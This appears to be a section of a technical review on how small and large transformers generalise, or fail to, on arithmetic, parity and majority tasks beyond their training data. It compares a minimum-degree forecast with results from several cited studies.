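In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) withheld one digit at a time from the operands. Their problems had two to four single-digit operands joined by plus and minus signs. The withheld digit never appeared as an operand or as the whole answer, but it could be part of a two-digit answer. They compared digits using a transformer the size of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) that had first trained on English text without numerals. The model did best when the withheld digit was 4, 5 or 6, and worst with 0, 9 or 1.

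Zeng and colleagues tested how the network had treated a missing operand by replacing it with other integers and checking which replacement reproduced the network's wrong answer. They did not compute a forecast from degree, so the second column of the table uses the formula (45 − k)/9. The percentages are shares of the wrong answers on problems with the missing digit as an operand, and they come from a single random seed.

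| Missing digit | Forecast | Most common reading | Second most common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 4 (41%) | 5 (35%) |
| 1 | 4.9 | 3 (59%) | 2 (22%) |
| 2 | 4.8 | 3 (76%) | 1 (11%) |
| 3 | 4.7 | 4 (70%) | 5 (17%) |
| 4 | 4.6 | 5 (79%) | 6 (5%) |
| 5 | 4.4 | 6 (80%) | 4 (9%) |
| 6 | 4.3 | 5 (79%) | 7 (4%) |
| 7 | 4.2 | 6 (89%) | 5 (1%) |
| 8 | 4.1 | 7 (88%) | 6 (6%) |
| 9 | 4.0 | 6 (53%) | 5 (37%) |

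The forecast correctly predicts the direction of the most common error for every digit except 5. It also explains why the network read 0 as 4 or 5 more often than as 1, and why the digits at the ends of the range were hardest. But the predicted shift is usually too large. For example, a withheld 8 acted like 7 rather than the predicted 4.

Zeng and colleagues propose that the network interpolates between digits with similar vectors. They counted how many other digits had a vector close to that of the withheld digit, and found more for the middle digits than for 0 or 9. Most errors in the table lie between the nearest digit and the average of all nine other digits, which is compatible with this proposal. They also think that carrying makes 9 harder. In base 8, where 7 is the highest digit, 0 and 7 were the hardest.

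When the missing digit was the right answer, the network made a different kind of error. It usually gave a neighbouring number, such as −1 instead of 0 (59% of errors) or 8 instead of 9 (66%). The prediction for missing operands doesn't cover these cases, because all the operands appeared in training and only the answer is new.

Zeng and colleagues also measured how many examples the network needs to learn a missing digit. None of their models, including two with a billion parameters, generalized to 0 without examples of it as an operand or as the whole answer. Adding 64 such examples to a training set of 10,000 raised the pretrained model's accuracy above 60%, and 1,024 raised it above 90%. A model without language pretraining needed about twice as many. Under the degree rule, the sum 0 + 3 = 3 determines what 0 contributes as the first of two operands, so one example for each operand position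 and problem length would be enough, far fewer than the network needed.

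## Addition and multiplication with withheld digit positions

Training data can also leave out a whole digit position. A network that trains only on numbers below 100 never sees a hundreds digit other than 0, so that input is frozen, and the degree rule predicts that the network will ignore it. Testing on numbers longer than those in training is the standard test of length generalization in arithmetic. Ordinary transformers usually score close to 0% on it, but their wrong answers are often regular enough to calculate in advance.

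### Two-digit sums in a longer layout

Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained very small GPTs (transformers that write text from left to right) on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. "OOD" means out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data. Adding one column involves two digits and an incoming carry, and all 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases appear in the training sums. Three-digit sums therefore need no new column rules.

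A training example looks like 49+07=056. For the first test, Shintani rewrote the same sums with an extra leading zero in each number, as in 049+007=0056, which left the values unchanged. Exact match, the share of answers with every digit right, fell from 0.920 to 0.0008.

This model used learned absolute position embeddings, with one trainable vector for each position in the string. The extra zeros shift almost every character to a new position. During training, the third character was always a plus sign or a digit in one fixed role, and the last three characters of the new answers are past the end of the longest training string.

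The degree rule doesn't explain this failure. If its inputs are digits sorted by place value, the hundreds digits are 0 in both layouts, so the inputs are the same and the rule predicts correct sums. If its inputs are the characters at each position in the string, the fourth position held a digit in training and now holds a plus sign, and the definition of degree doesn't specify what a plus sign contributes.

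Shintani also tried simplified versions of position schemes designed for arithmetic. The best of them raised single-character accuracy from 0.201 to 0.357, but exact match stayed near zero. Only adding the longer layout to the training data made a large difference, raising exact match on that layout to 0.443 but lowering it to 0.589 on the original one.

### The hundreds digit as a carry flag

With both layouts in training, the operands have a hundreds position, but it always holds a 0. The hundreds digit of the answer is then 1 if the tens column produces a carry, and 0 otherwise. The thousands digit is always 0. As in the binary adder, the forecast comes from replacing the frozen digits with 0, so the network should add only the last two digits of each number:

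| Sum | Right answer | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 241 + 320 | 0561 | 0061 |
| 289 + 173 | 0462 | 0162 |
| 782 + 289 | 1071 | 0171 |

Shintani found this error at the hundreds digit. The evidence comes from logits, the scores the network gives each possible digit before converting them to probabilities. The table shows the average logit of the digit that would only signal a carry, minus the logit of the correct digit. A difference of 5 means odds of about 150 to 1 in favor of the carry digit.

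| Training data | No carry into hundreds | Carry into hundreds | Carry into thousands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both layouts | +288.0 | +98.9 | +238.8 |
| With extra copies of old examples | +335.9 | +101.7 | +271.5 |
| With examples aimed at this error | −109.9 | −105.2 | −30.1 |

The extra copies rule out longer training as the reason for the change. The content of the new examples mattered.

Shintani did not test the degree rule, and the carry flag can't distinguish it from other explanations. Any account in which a network ignores inputs that were constant in training predicts the same error. An account based on similarity to training examples also predicts it, because the training sum that shares the most digits with 241 + 320 is 041 + 020, whose answer is 0061.

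The targeted examples improved the whole answer much less. On sums with no carry into the hundreds, the share with both upper digits right rose from almost nothing to 69%, but both lower digits were also right in only 5% of those cases. Shintani then compared several kinds of additional data and found that examples that taught only the upper digits barely helped. Examples that taught the lower digits together with the right upper digits raised exact match on these sums to 0.541, versus 0.310 for a control with the same amount of extra data. A two-layer model reached 0.733 with the same kind of examples.

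In that larger model, 95% to 97% of the remaining errors with correct upper digits affected only the tens digit. The predicted digit was usually too low when the tens column produced no carry and too high when it did. For random operands, the correct tens digit averages about 6.1 without a carry and 2.8 with one, so even a randomly chosen wrong digit would tend to err in these directions, which may explain part of the pattern. Examples aimed at the tens errors raised exact match from 0.664 to 0.822 on sums with a carry into the thousands, averaged over 10 random seeds.

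The degree rule predicts no errors in the tens and units, since these digits vary freely in training. However, the rule describes a function that fits all the training data, and a model that gets 59% of its two-digit sums right hasn't learned such a function. The later stages may therefore come from incomplete learning in very small networks. They don't show which function a network learns when several fit equally well.

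### Larger networks that drop digits

Larger networks give a cleaner test of the frozen-digit forecast. In *It Ain't That Bad*, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a three-layer GPT on 10,000 three-digit sums and a six-layer one on 50,000 three-digit products. They padded the numbers with zeros, so the higher positions existed in training but always held a 0.

Given 1,349 + 2,705, the addition model outputs 1,054, which is 349 + 705. Given 3,128 × 4,256, the multiplication model outputs 32,768, which is 128 × 256, although the right answer is 13,312,768. The researchers checked all pairs of numbers below 10,000 and found that the models' outputs always matched this pattern of ignoring the thousands digits.

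They describe the pattern as arithmetic modulo 1,000, but the model reduces only the operands, not the answer. It gives 1,054 for the sum above, rather than 54, because carries out of the hundreds column occurred in training.

The same study also fixed the units digit of every training number at 0 in one version, and the tens digit in another. Accuracy on the unseen sums was 0% in both versions, and the answers matched the sums obtained by replacing the fixed digit with 0 in each operand. For example, a model trained only on numbers with a tens digit of 0 should answer 123 + 456 with 509, the sum of 103 and 406. The error therefore isn't limited to long numbers or leading digits.

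The lemma about frozen bits in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* leads us to expect this. Its argument also works for digits, whether we define degree by powers of integers, powers of roots of unity or the number of digits involved. The forecast for a frozen position therefore doesn't depend on that choice, unlike the forecast for a missing 5.

Models are far more accurate when only one digit is withheld from a position than when that position always holds a 0 in training. When Lee and colleagues withheld only the digit 5 from one position, their models still got most of the affected sums right. A likely reason is that a network has to use a position that holds nine different digits in training, but can ignore one that always holds a 0.

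The AND of 20 bits was an exception to the frozen-bit forecast, possibly because a network can check for a 0 without using positions. The contrast with addition fits this explanation, since adding two numbers requires matching the digits in each column.

### Predicting which long sums come out right

In a follow-up study, *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested the forecast on a wider range of lengths. They trained six-layer GPTs with learned absolute positions on about 100,000 sums each. A model trained on sums whose longer operand had four digits was always correct up to four digits and always wrong from five to nine. All of its answers to the longer sums matched the forecast with dropped digits. Across seven training sets, at least 99.5% of answers matched at every longer length.

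Their explanation also covers Shintani's carry flag. In training on n-digit numbers, the answer digit at position n + 1 is always the carry, 0 or 1, and all later digits are 0. If the leading digits of both operands are always 6 or more, the answer always begins with a 1, so they expect the model to wrongly write that 1 in front of smaller sums too. The degree rule gives the same prediction, because a constant has the lowest possible degree.

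For multiplication, a model trained on three-digit numbers matched the forecast on 97% to 99% of longer products. Another, trained on two- to four-digit numbers, matched it on 67% to 76%, but it hadn't fully learned the training task, since it got only 80.5% of four-digit products right.

Modular addition is a better test than ordinary addition because dropping digits sometimes leaves the answer correct. The task is to give the remainder after dividing the sum by a modulus p. Suppose training covers four-digit numbers, and let A and B be the numbers formed by the operands' digits above the fourth. Dropping these digits lowers the sum by 10,000 × (A + B), so the remainder stays correct exactly when p divides this number.

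For p = 100 it always does. For p = 150, A + B has to be a multiple of 3, which happens about a third of the time. For p = 101, A + B has to be a multiple of 101, which is impossible with five-digit operands because A + B is at most 18. The table compares these forecasts with the accuracies Xu and colleagues measured, in percent.

| Modulus | Forecast, 5 digits | Measured | Forecast, 7 digits | Measured |
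|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 101 | 0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 150 | 33.3 | 33.2 | 33.3 | 32.3 |
| 201 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

These are among the most accurate forecasts of extrapolation errors in arithmetic. They follow from the model ignoring frozen digits, so they support minimum-degree bias no more than any other explanation that predicts the model will ignore those digits.

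### Relative positions

The forecast depends on how the network represents positions. In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add numbers of up to five digits. With absolute positions, the best model got 3.1% of six-digit sums right, and no model got any ten-digit sums right. With relative positions, where attention uses the distance between two characters, the best models in the main comparison got about 98% of sums right at 15 digits and 21% at 20.

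The degree rule makes the same prediction for both kinds of network because they were trained on the same task. The prediction is wrong for the second kind, which works with distances between positions and can apply what it learns about one column to all the others. The degree rule doesn't account for this because it treats every column as a separate input.

The theory in the follow-up by Xu and colleagues errs in the opposite direction, predicting too few failures. It predicts that relative positions should fail only when a carry has to pass through more columns than in training. For training on n-digit numbers, this requires n − 1 neighbouring columns that each sum to 9, so the predicted failure rate is below 1/10ⁿ⁻¹, or 0.01% for five-digit training. At 20 digits, the measured failure rate was 79% for the best model in the main comparison and 43% for another model whose errors Jelassi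 and colleagues analysed in detail. Carries do matter, though, since nearly all the failures in that analysis involved at least three carries, with two in a row, and the wrong digits were mostly among the first two of the answer.

The digits that a network with absolute positions drops seem to depend on where the padding goes. When padding follows each number, the extra places in longer numbers hold the lowest digits. On addition without carries, absolute-position models trained with this format usually got the five leftmost digits right. The zero-padded models lost the leftmost digits instead, which suggests that the network ignores places in the string that were unused in training, whatever their place value.

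One result, on multiplication modulo 100, doesn't fit this pattern. The answer depends only on the last two digits of each number, and with this padding, those digits of long numbers fall in positions that held only padding during training. An absolute-position model still got 88% of the answers right at 35 digits. Jelassi and colleagues point out that the answer has a constant length in this task, but this doesn't explain how the network reads digits from those positions.

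### Longer multiplication and a few long examples

Models with relative positions extrapolated poorly to longer numbers in ordinary multiplication. Jelassi and colleagues trained models to multiply numbers of up to five digits by numbers of up to three digits. With a three-digit second number, accuracy fell to 0% when the first number had six digits. With a two-digit second number, accuracy was at most 17% when the first number had six digits and 0% when it had seven.

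A column of an addition always contains two digits and a carry. In multiplication, the k-th digit of the product depends on every pair of digits whose positions add up to k + 1. When both numbers get longer, there are more such pairs, so a rule learned for short numbers doesn't simply repeat in further columns. Xu and colleagues think the main difficulty is finding and adding these pairs. That can't be the whole explanation here, because the second number never had more than three digits.

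Jelassi and colleagues solved this by adding a few long examples to the training set, a method they call priming. When 50 of the 5,000 training examples were products of 35-digit and three-digit numbers, accuracy at 35 digits rose to almost 100%. Training first on short products and then on long ones required about 1,000 long examples, and the model could no longer multiply short numbers.

Priming makes the frozen positions vary, so the original forecast no longer applies. But the model learned only the lengths in its training data. Priming with 35-digit numbers didn't help at intermediate lengths, and priming with even lengths helped only at even lengths. These failures resemble the effect of withholding a combination of values from training. When the model is primed only with 35-digit numbers, for example, it sees numbers with a digit in the 20th place and numbers with padding in the 21st,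 but never a 20-digit number, which has both. Priming with about 500 examples spread over all lengths from 6 to 35 gave more than 95% accuracy at every length in that range.

### Digit order, hints and carries

Other fixes still train only on short examples but present them differently. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou and colleagues trained every position vector by placing several problems in each training sequence and shifting their positions. Accuracy on ordinary addition was still no better than chance for numbers five or more digits longer than those in training, so untrained position vectors can't be the only cause of failure.

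The harder part is finding the digits that belong together. Zhou and colleagues added index hints, which are letters that label each column. With hints and reversed answers, 54 + 37 = 91 becomes a5b4+a3b7>b1a9. The network can then find the right digits by matching letters instead of counting places. With these hints, models generalized to longer random sums in either digit order.

However, random sums rarely contain long carries. Two random digits sum to 9 with probability 1/10, so a carry passes through ten given columns with a probability of at most 1 in 10 billion. Long carries are therefore in effect withheld even when the training set is large. Zhou and colleagues tested models on sums such as 381 + 619 = 1000, where the carry runs through the whole number. Models that wrote the answer in the usual order failed on longer sums of this kind. When models wrote the answer in reverse, most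 runs were perfect at 50 digits once the training sums went beyond 40 digits.

Reversed order helps because the network can work out each carry from what it has just written. The two digits in the previous column produce a carry if they sum to more than 9 and no carry if they sum to less than 9. If they sum to exactly 9, the answer digit in that column is 0 if there was a carry and 9 if there wasn't. Each new digit therefore depends on at most five others, however long the numbers are. In the usual order, the first digit of the answer can depend on every digit of both numbers.

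The usual order can also work if training contains enough long carries. Zhou and colleagues chose the length of the carry chain uniformly at random, then picked a random sum with a chain of that length. With this sampling and index hints, models extended usual-order addition even to the hardest carries.

Reversing the order of the answer's digits doesn't make a network use the digit in a frozen position. In Xu, Pan and colleagues' experiments, the models that dropped the thousands digits wrote their answers in reverse. Models that wrote answers in the usual order made the same errors and took about 7.4 times as long to train.

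### Abacus embeddings

*Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024) introduced Abacus embeddings, which build the column labels into the network. Each digit receives a vector for its place in its number, so digits in the same column share a vector when the numbers are written units first. During training, the count starts from a random number, so the vectors for later places also receive some training. Models trained on numbers of up to 20 digits could add 100-digit numbers.

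This result makes sense if the main obstacle is lining up the columns. Abacus embeddings contain no rule for adding or carrying, and the training sums are still short, but the embeddings change which function the network extends most easily.

The gain was much smaller in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026), which trained an existing language model, Qwen3-0.6B, on sums of up to 20 digits. The paper compared ordinary training with an Abacus-style scheme and with extra number features, which add a vector for the value of each whole number. The table gives exact match in percent, with a larger model, Lucie-7B, for comparison.

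| Model and method | Longest numbers in training | Trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, ordinary | 20 | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, number features | 20 | 98.5 | 73.4 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Abacus | 20 | 91.8 | 72.9 | 34.2 |
| Lucie-7B, ordinary | 30 | 98.6 | 13.6 | 2.3 |
| Lucie-7B, number features | 30 | 99.1 | 33.6 | 8.2 |

Abacus gives the best result at 23 and 24 digits, but its 34% accuracy is far below the original success at 100 digits. These models had also trained on ordinary text, which probably contains some longer numbers, so the higher positions may not have been strictly frozen. Exact-match accuracy doesn't show whether the wrong answers came from dropped digits.

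Barman and colleagues also checked whether the models' internal states contained the necessary information. In an ordinary Llama-3.2-1B model, a simple linear classifier could read the last digit of the sum from the internal state only 12.7% of the time, little better than guessing. Number features raised this to 84.8%, but accuracy on sums three or four digits longer than in training was still only 0.1%, so access to that digit wasn't enough for the model to add longer numbers.

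### How far addition and multiplication extend

*Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) summarizes the results of special formats and position schemes as high but imperfect accuracy at two to three times the training length. The original Abacus result extends further, to five times. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* reports that an earlier method was also unreliable: changing only the random seed could move a model from near-perfect 100-digit addition to 0% accuracy at 90 digits.

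Most successful extrapolation in multiplication keeps one number short. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) lists a result for position coupling, which gives matching digits the same position label. A model trained with this method to multiply numbers of up to 40 digits by a two-digit number still worked when the longer number had 100 digits or more. A looped transformer, which applies the same layers repeatedly, extrapolated from 11 to 16 binary digits, also with one number of at most two digits.

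The longest extrapolation came from a different architecture that also used an external tool. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained Mamba, a state space model, which reads a sequence while updating a fixed-size memory. The training data were step-by-step multiplication solutions with tool use, in which the first number had up to 20 digits. The model then multiplied numbers of up to 1,000 digits, the longest tested, without losing accuracy. Transformers trained on the same solutions generally did worse on longer problems.

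General-purpose language models can also lose accuracy on longer sums, even when the prompt contains the rule for addition. Barman and colleagues gave models a step-by-step procedure for addition and asked them to write out every step. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% at five digits to 39% at 35, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 82% to 0%. Of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct five-digit sums, only 24 came with a fully correct sequence of steps. The degree rule can't be used to predict these errors, because nobody withheld a known set of lengths from the models' training. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so we can't infer from their scores how well the strongest models of late 2026 add long numbers.

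## Parity and majority on longer inputs

A parity problem can be made longer by adding minus ones within a fixed number of positions or by adding positions, and minimum-degree bias predicts different outputs in the two cases. If training inputs have at most 20 minus ones, the predicted output has the same sign on every input with more than 20. If they have at most 20 positions, the predicted output on longer inputs is the parity of the first 20 bits, so it varies from one input to the next. Accuracy near 50% on a broad mix of longer inputs is consistent with both predictions and with guessing.

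### More minus ones: the perceptron experiment

Abbe and colleagues trained a multilayer perceptron with four hidden layers to compute the parity of 15 bits. In separate runs, they limited each training input to at most 6, 7, 8, 9 or 10 minus ones, and in another run they trained on all inputs. They measured the total squared weight at each degree in the function the network learned.

We can calculate what these weights should be by multiplying out the formula for parity with at most r minus ones. Each product of j bits gets a weight of C(14 − j, r − j), with alternating signs. For r = 6, each product of six bits has a weight of 1, each single bit has −1287, and the constant is 3003. The table shows how extreme these functions are compared with true parity, which has a constant of 0 and an average squared output of 1.

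| Most minus ones in training | Share of inputs seen | Constant term | Average squared output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30% | 3003 | 75 million |
| 7 | 50% | −3432 | 195 million |
| 8 | 70% | 3003 | 326 million |
| 9 | 85% | −2002 | 345 million |
| 10 | 94% | 1001 | 226 million |

For r = 6, the interpolator's output on an unseen input typically has a magnitude of about 10,000, although every training answer is +1 or −1.

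The perceptron matched the forecast only in direction. As training inputs had fewer minus ones, the weight on the full 15-bit product fell and the weights on short products grew. Abbe and colleagues claim only this trend and don't report a constant near 3003. The gradual fall departs from the rule, which gives the full product zero weight whenever the cap on minus ones is below 15.

The leakage coefficient doesn't help here. For r = 6, a function made of 90% true parity and 10% minimum-degree interpolator would still have a constant of 300 and an average squared output of about 750,000. A network with ordinary-sized outputs can be such a mixture only if it is almost entirely true parity.

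The falling weight on the full product is also weak evidence for low degree, because it falls even for an interpolator that favours long products. The interpolator that outputs 0 on every unseen input gives the full product a weight equal to the share of inputs seen, which falls from 0.94 to 0.30 as the cap drops from 10 to 6. It still keeps most of its weight on long products, with about 83% of its squared weight on products of 14 or 15 bits when r = 7. The evidence for the degree rule is therefore the growing weight on short products.

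The experiment does not test the sign forecast, because Abbe and colleagues report weights by degree rather than the output for each number of minus ones.

They also used the effect to speed up learning. Their method trains a network on inputs with few minus ones, then raises the limit on minus ones in stages, so that each stage adds slightly longer products to those already learned. A perceptron learned the parity of 30 bits when the limit rose by one at a time, but failed without the stages, even with 100,000 random examples. The low-degree explanation is incomplete, however, because only about 16 of 100,000 random 30-bit inputs should have five or fewer minus ones, so the early stages had far too few examples to determine an interpolator.

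### More positions, and the need for padding

Applying the degree rule to extra positions requires giving them a value in training. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* sets them all to +1, so they become frozen bits and the minimum-degree interpolator uses only the positions that varied.

The same work proves that if training is equally likely to produce any function that fits the short inputs, the average error on long inputs is the same for every target. Any success on longer inputs therefore has to come from a bias in the network or the training method toward some of these functions.

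Padding with +1 leaves parity unchanged but can change the majority. The majority of a single vote of −1 is −1, but adding two +1s gives (−1, +1, +1), whose majority is +1. If training includes both lengths, this input must be labeled −1 when it is a padded single vote and +1 when it is three actual votes.

Padding with balanced pairs, each a +1 and a −1, solves this because it leaves the difference between the two sides unchanged. The degree rule then predicts that the network will count only the votes in the positions that varied. For random votes, the accuracy of this forecast depends on ρ, the share of the positions that varied in training. For long inputs it is approximately

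1/2 + arcsin(√ρ)/π,

which is 75% at twice the training length and 70% at three times. The forecast for parity drops to 50% as soon as the input has one extra random bit.

Most of the transformers in the experiments below did not use such padding, so the positions after the end of a short string were empty. The prediction for frozen positions applies to these transformers only if an empty position works like a constant one.

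### Wrong answers outside the trained range

Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, tested both kinds of longer parity problem. They fine-tuned (further trained) LaMDA, a family of Google language models that had already learned from ordinary text. The models had to answer directly, with 0 for an even number of 1s and 1 for an odd number.

One experiment varied the number of bits. Models were trained on strings of 10 to 21 bits according to the main text, or 3 to 20 according to the appendix, and tested on strings of up to 40 bits. Accuracy was near perfect on the trained lengths and fell quickly beyond them. Models from 244 million to 64 billion parameters all failed in much the same way.

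The other experiment kept the length at 30 bits and varied the number of 1s. Training strings had between 10 and 20 of them, and test strings had between 1 and 30. Accuracy was 100% within the trained range and about 50% on average outside it.

This average hides a regular pattern, which Anil and colleagues describe in a footnote. When the number of 1s was outside the range, accuracy alternated between 0% and near 100% with each additional 1. The models gave a constant answer that depended on whether the string had many more 0s or many more 1s, rather than guessing.

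The degree rule predicts this alternation. Because the training inputs and the target are symmetric in the positions, the minimum-degree interpolator depends only on the number of 1s. It is the polynomial of degree 10 that passes through the 11 training answers. As with a simple cap on minus ones, all its roots lie within the trained range, so its sign below 10 matches its sign at 10, and its sign above 20 matches its sign at 20. Both 10 and 20 are even, so the rule predicts 0 on both sides.

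The footnote most naturally means that the models answered 0 when 0s dominated and 1 when 1s dominated. If so, the forecast gets one side right and the other wrong:

| Number of 1s | Forecast | Answers of the fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | always 0 | always 0 |
| 10 to 20 | correct | correct |
| 21 to 30 | always 0 | always 1 |

Accuracy alone can't distinguish the forecast from the models' answers. If each count of 1s is equally common in testing, both are right for 9 of the 19 unseen counts, or 47%.

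Like the degree rule, similarity to trained inputs fails to predict the models' answers above 20. The closest trained number to any of these values is 20, whose answer is 0, so similarity predicts 0 for all of them. Outside the trained range, the models seem to have reported the majority of the bits instead of their parity. Earlier training on text may have contributed, for example by creating a tendency to repeat the most common symbol, but the experiment doesn't test this.

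Changing the upper limit of the training range from 20 to 19 would distinguish a network that reports the majority from one that follows the degree rule or similarity. Because 19 is odd, the degree rule and similarity would both predict that the answer for larger numbers changes from 0 to 1. A network that reports the majority would answer 1 with either limit. Testing for this change requires results from both training ranges.

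### Counting ones and counting positions

Anil and colleagues conclude that the number of 1s is a better measure of length for transformers than the number of bits. They suggest that the models count all the 1s at once instead of working through the string from left to right. *Transformer Working Memory Enables Regular Language Reasoning and Natural Language Length Extrapolation* (2023) gives a similar explanation. On this account, a model fails on a longer string because the total number of 1s never occurred in training. It can fail on a string of familiar length for the same reason if the string contains unusually many 1s.

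*ALTA* (2024) mainly describes a compiler that turns symbolic programs into transformer weights, but it also reports the accuracy of transformers that learned parity from examples, broken down by string length and number of 1s. Training strings had up to 20 bits and test strings had 21 to 40. The transformers had some success on longer strings, but none on strings with more 1s than in training.

They behaved like a program that counts the 1s and then looks up whether the total is even. Such a program works at any length if the total occurred in training. A network that ignored every position after the 20th would instead be right about half the time on random 40-bit strings, even when the total had occurred in training. The result therefore favours the forecast for a cap on minus ones over the forecast for frozen positions. It doesn't show whether the answers beyond the cap were constant,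 because *ALTA* describes the failure only in terms of accuracy.

One of the compiled programs would solve the task at every length by passing a running parity from each position to the next, one layer at a time. It has fewer rules than the counting program but needs more layers. A transformer that applies the same layer repeatedly could in principle learn this program and handle strings with as many bits as it has layers. In practice, all the trained variants behaved like the counting program.

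Counting ones can't explain every failure on parity. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, accuracy on parity without written steps was no better than chance on strings five or more tokens longer than those in training. Training on 40-bit strings would cover most totals of ones up to 30, and a random 45-bit string has more than 30 ones less than 1% of the time. A network that counted accurately should therefore do well on 45-bit strings.

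One possible reason is that the network hadn't learned parity even on the training lengths. Zhou and colleagues mention several earlier studies in which transformers couldn't fit parity data above some minimum length. The degree rule doesn't predict how such a network will extrapolate.

### What packing leaves unseen

Zhou and colleagues' training method also changes which inputs count as unseen. As in their addition experiments, they packed several problems into each training sequence and shifted the problems' positions. Suppose the longest parity problem has 40 bits. Without packing, the 45th place in the sequence might never hold a bit, and its position vector would stay close to its random starting value. With packing, the 45th place often holds a bit from the second or third problem, so its vector gets trained and the network is more likely to treat all places alike.

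Zhou and colleagues tested the network on one problem at a time, without packing or shifting. Training had covered every position in the sequence, but no individual problem with 45 bits. The answer to such a problem depended on more bits than in any training problem, and on bits further back.

The degree rule needs a fixed list of inputs, and packing makes the choice of list matter. If the inputs are places in the sequence, the later ones now vary during training, but the correct answer is not a simple function of those places because it depends on where the current problem begins. If the inputs are places within a problem, the 45th place still never occurs in training, and the rule still predicts the parity of the first 40 bits. Packing therefore removes one cause of failure, untrained position vectors, but training still lacks the longer problems needed to change the rule's prediction.

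### Finding the most frequent symbol

Using the same training method, Zhou and colleagues found strong length generalization on a task related to majority. The network reads a sequence of symbols from an alphabet of 52 and must output the most frequent one, with ties excluded. Every model they trained remained perfectly accurate up to at least ten symbols beyond its training length. Even models trained on at most 10 symbols had a median accuracy of 50% at length 60, compared with about 2% for random guessing among the 52 symbols.

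Perfect accuracy contradicts the prediction for frozen positions. A network that ignored the added positions would be wrong whenever the later symbols changed which symbol was most common. With two symbols, this would happen on about a quarter of random inputs at twice the training length.

A transformer can do better because attention computes averages. If one layer gives every position the same attention weight, it produces the share of each symbol in the sequence. The network then has to pick the largest share, which is the same step for a sequence of 10 symbols as for one of 60. Averaging also lets the network count symbols at positions that no training problem reached.

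The same average is much less useful for parity than for majority, which has one boundary, at one half, for every length. Changing a single 0 to a 1 reverses the parity, but it changes the share of 1s by only 1/20 in a 20-bit string and 1/50 in a 50-bit string. A network that uses shares would have to detect smaller differences as strings get longer, and the boundaries it learned at length 20 would be in the wrong places at length 50.

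The degree rule can't explain this difference between the tasks, because for a given list of inputs it predicts that the network ignores the same positions in both. The success on majority is also consistent with the earlier prediction that a network will always answer +1 if −1 is never the most common symbol in training. Here any symbol could be the most common in a short sequence, so no constant answer fitted the data.

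### Writing out the running parity

A scratchpad is space where a model writes intermediate steps before its answer. For parity, these steps can be the parity of the first bit, of the first two bits, and so on. Each new value is the product of the previous value and the next bit. This function has degree 2, but all four combinations of its two inputs occur in even the shortest training problems, so the degree rule predicts no wrong steps at any string length.

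The forecast assumes that the network can find the right two bits, which turned out to be the difficulty. Anil and colleagues fine-tuned LaMDA models to write the running parity, but the models still failed on longer strings, making mistakes even in the early steps. The third step of a 40-bit problem requires the same calculation as the third step of a 10-bit problem, so the models were probably reading the wrong bits.

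Anil and colleagues then padded the input and the scratchpad so that the relevant bit was always at the same distance from the step that needed it. This helped but didn't solve the problem. They attribute the remaining errors to distractors, the other input bits that compete for attention.

Zhou and colleagues made the bits easier to find with index hints, the letters that they also used to label columns in addition. The scratchpad lists only the hints that precede a 1, and writes + or − for the running parity after each of them. For the string 00110, the whole sequence is

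a0b0c1d1e0>+c-d+

and the final + means that the number of 1s is even. Because the scratchpad skips the 0s, each new sign is simply the opposite of the last one. This is a function of degree 1. The rest of the work is a search for the next 1.

With this format, some models trained on strings of up to 30 bits had perfect accuracy on 50-bit strings, as did all models trained on strings of up to 40 bits. Zhou and colleagues describe this as the first strong length generalization on parity by transformers trained from scratch.

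*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) used a pointer instead of letters. Each step contains a pointer to a position, the bit at that position and the parity so far. A model trained on up to 30 bits did well at 50 bits, but at 55 its success depended on the random seed. The degree rule doesn't explain this difference, since the calculation in each step is the same at both lengths.

*Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* offers an explanation of why written steps help. It treats them as an extra value at each existing position rather than as additional positions. The steps lengthen the sequence but simplify the function the network has to learn.

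When Zhou and colleagues added a scratchpad of written steps to the task of finding the most frequent symbol, the models learned more slowly and their final answers on longer sequences became less accurate. The original scratchpad required the network to sort its entries, but a version without sorting had a similar effect. Attention can find the most frequent symbol directly, so writing out steps made an easy task harder.

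### Language models with and without written reasoning

Models can also write steps without any fine-tuning on the task. Anil and colleagues rephrased parity as a series of coin flips and gave the 128-billion-parameter version of LaMDA a few short worked examples in the prompt. The model could then write out 20 steps with what they call "highly nontrivial accuracy". When they also fine-tuned it on prompts of this kind, the error rate per step stayed roughly constant along the solution. At an error rate of 1% per step, for example, the model would get all 20 steps right 82% of the time. Accuracy would fall smoothly with length, whereas the degree rule predicts a sudden change at the end of the trained range.

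Without written steps, much newer models can fail on very short strings. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, looked for the longest length at which a model makes no errors. When GPT-5.2 had to answer directly, it was right on all 30 strings of one to four bits, but it wrongly called 11000 odd. One error is enough to set this limit, so the result doesn't measure the model's accuracy on the other 31 five-bit strings.

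Such limits also depend on the prompt's wording. In Sato's multiplication tests, the limit for the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model, ranged from 26 to 43 across five phrasings. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, so models released since may not make the same error on 11000.

The minimum-degree rule can't predict this error because the training data didn't exclude five-bit strings or strings with two 1s, and it certainly included many longer strings of digits.

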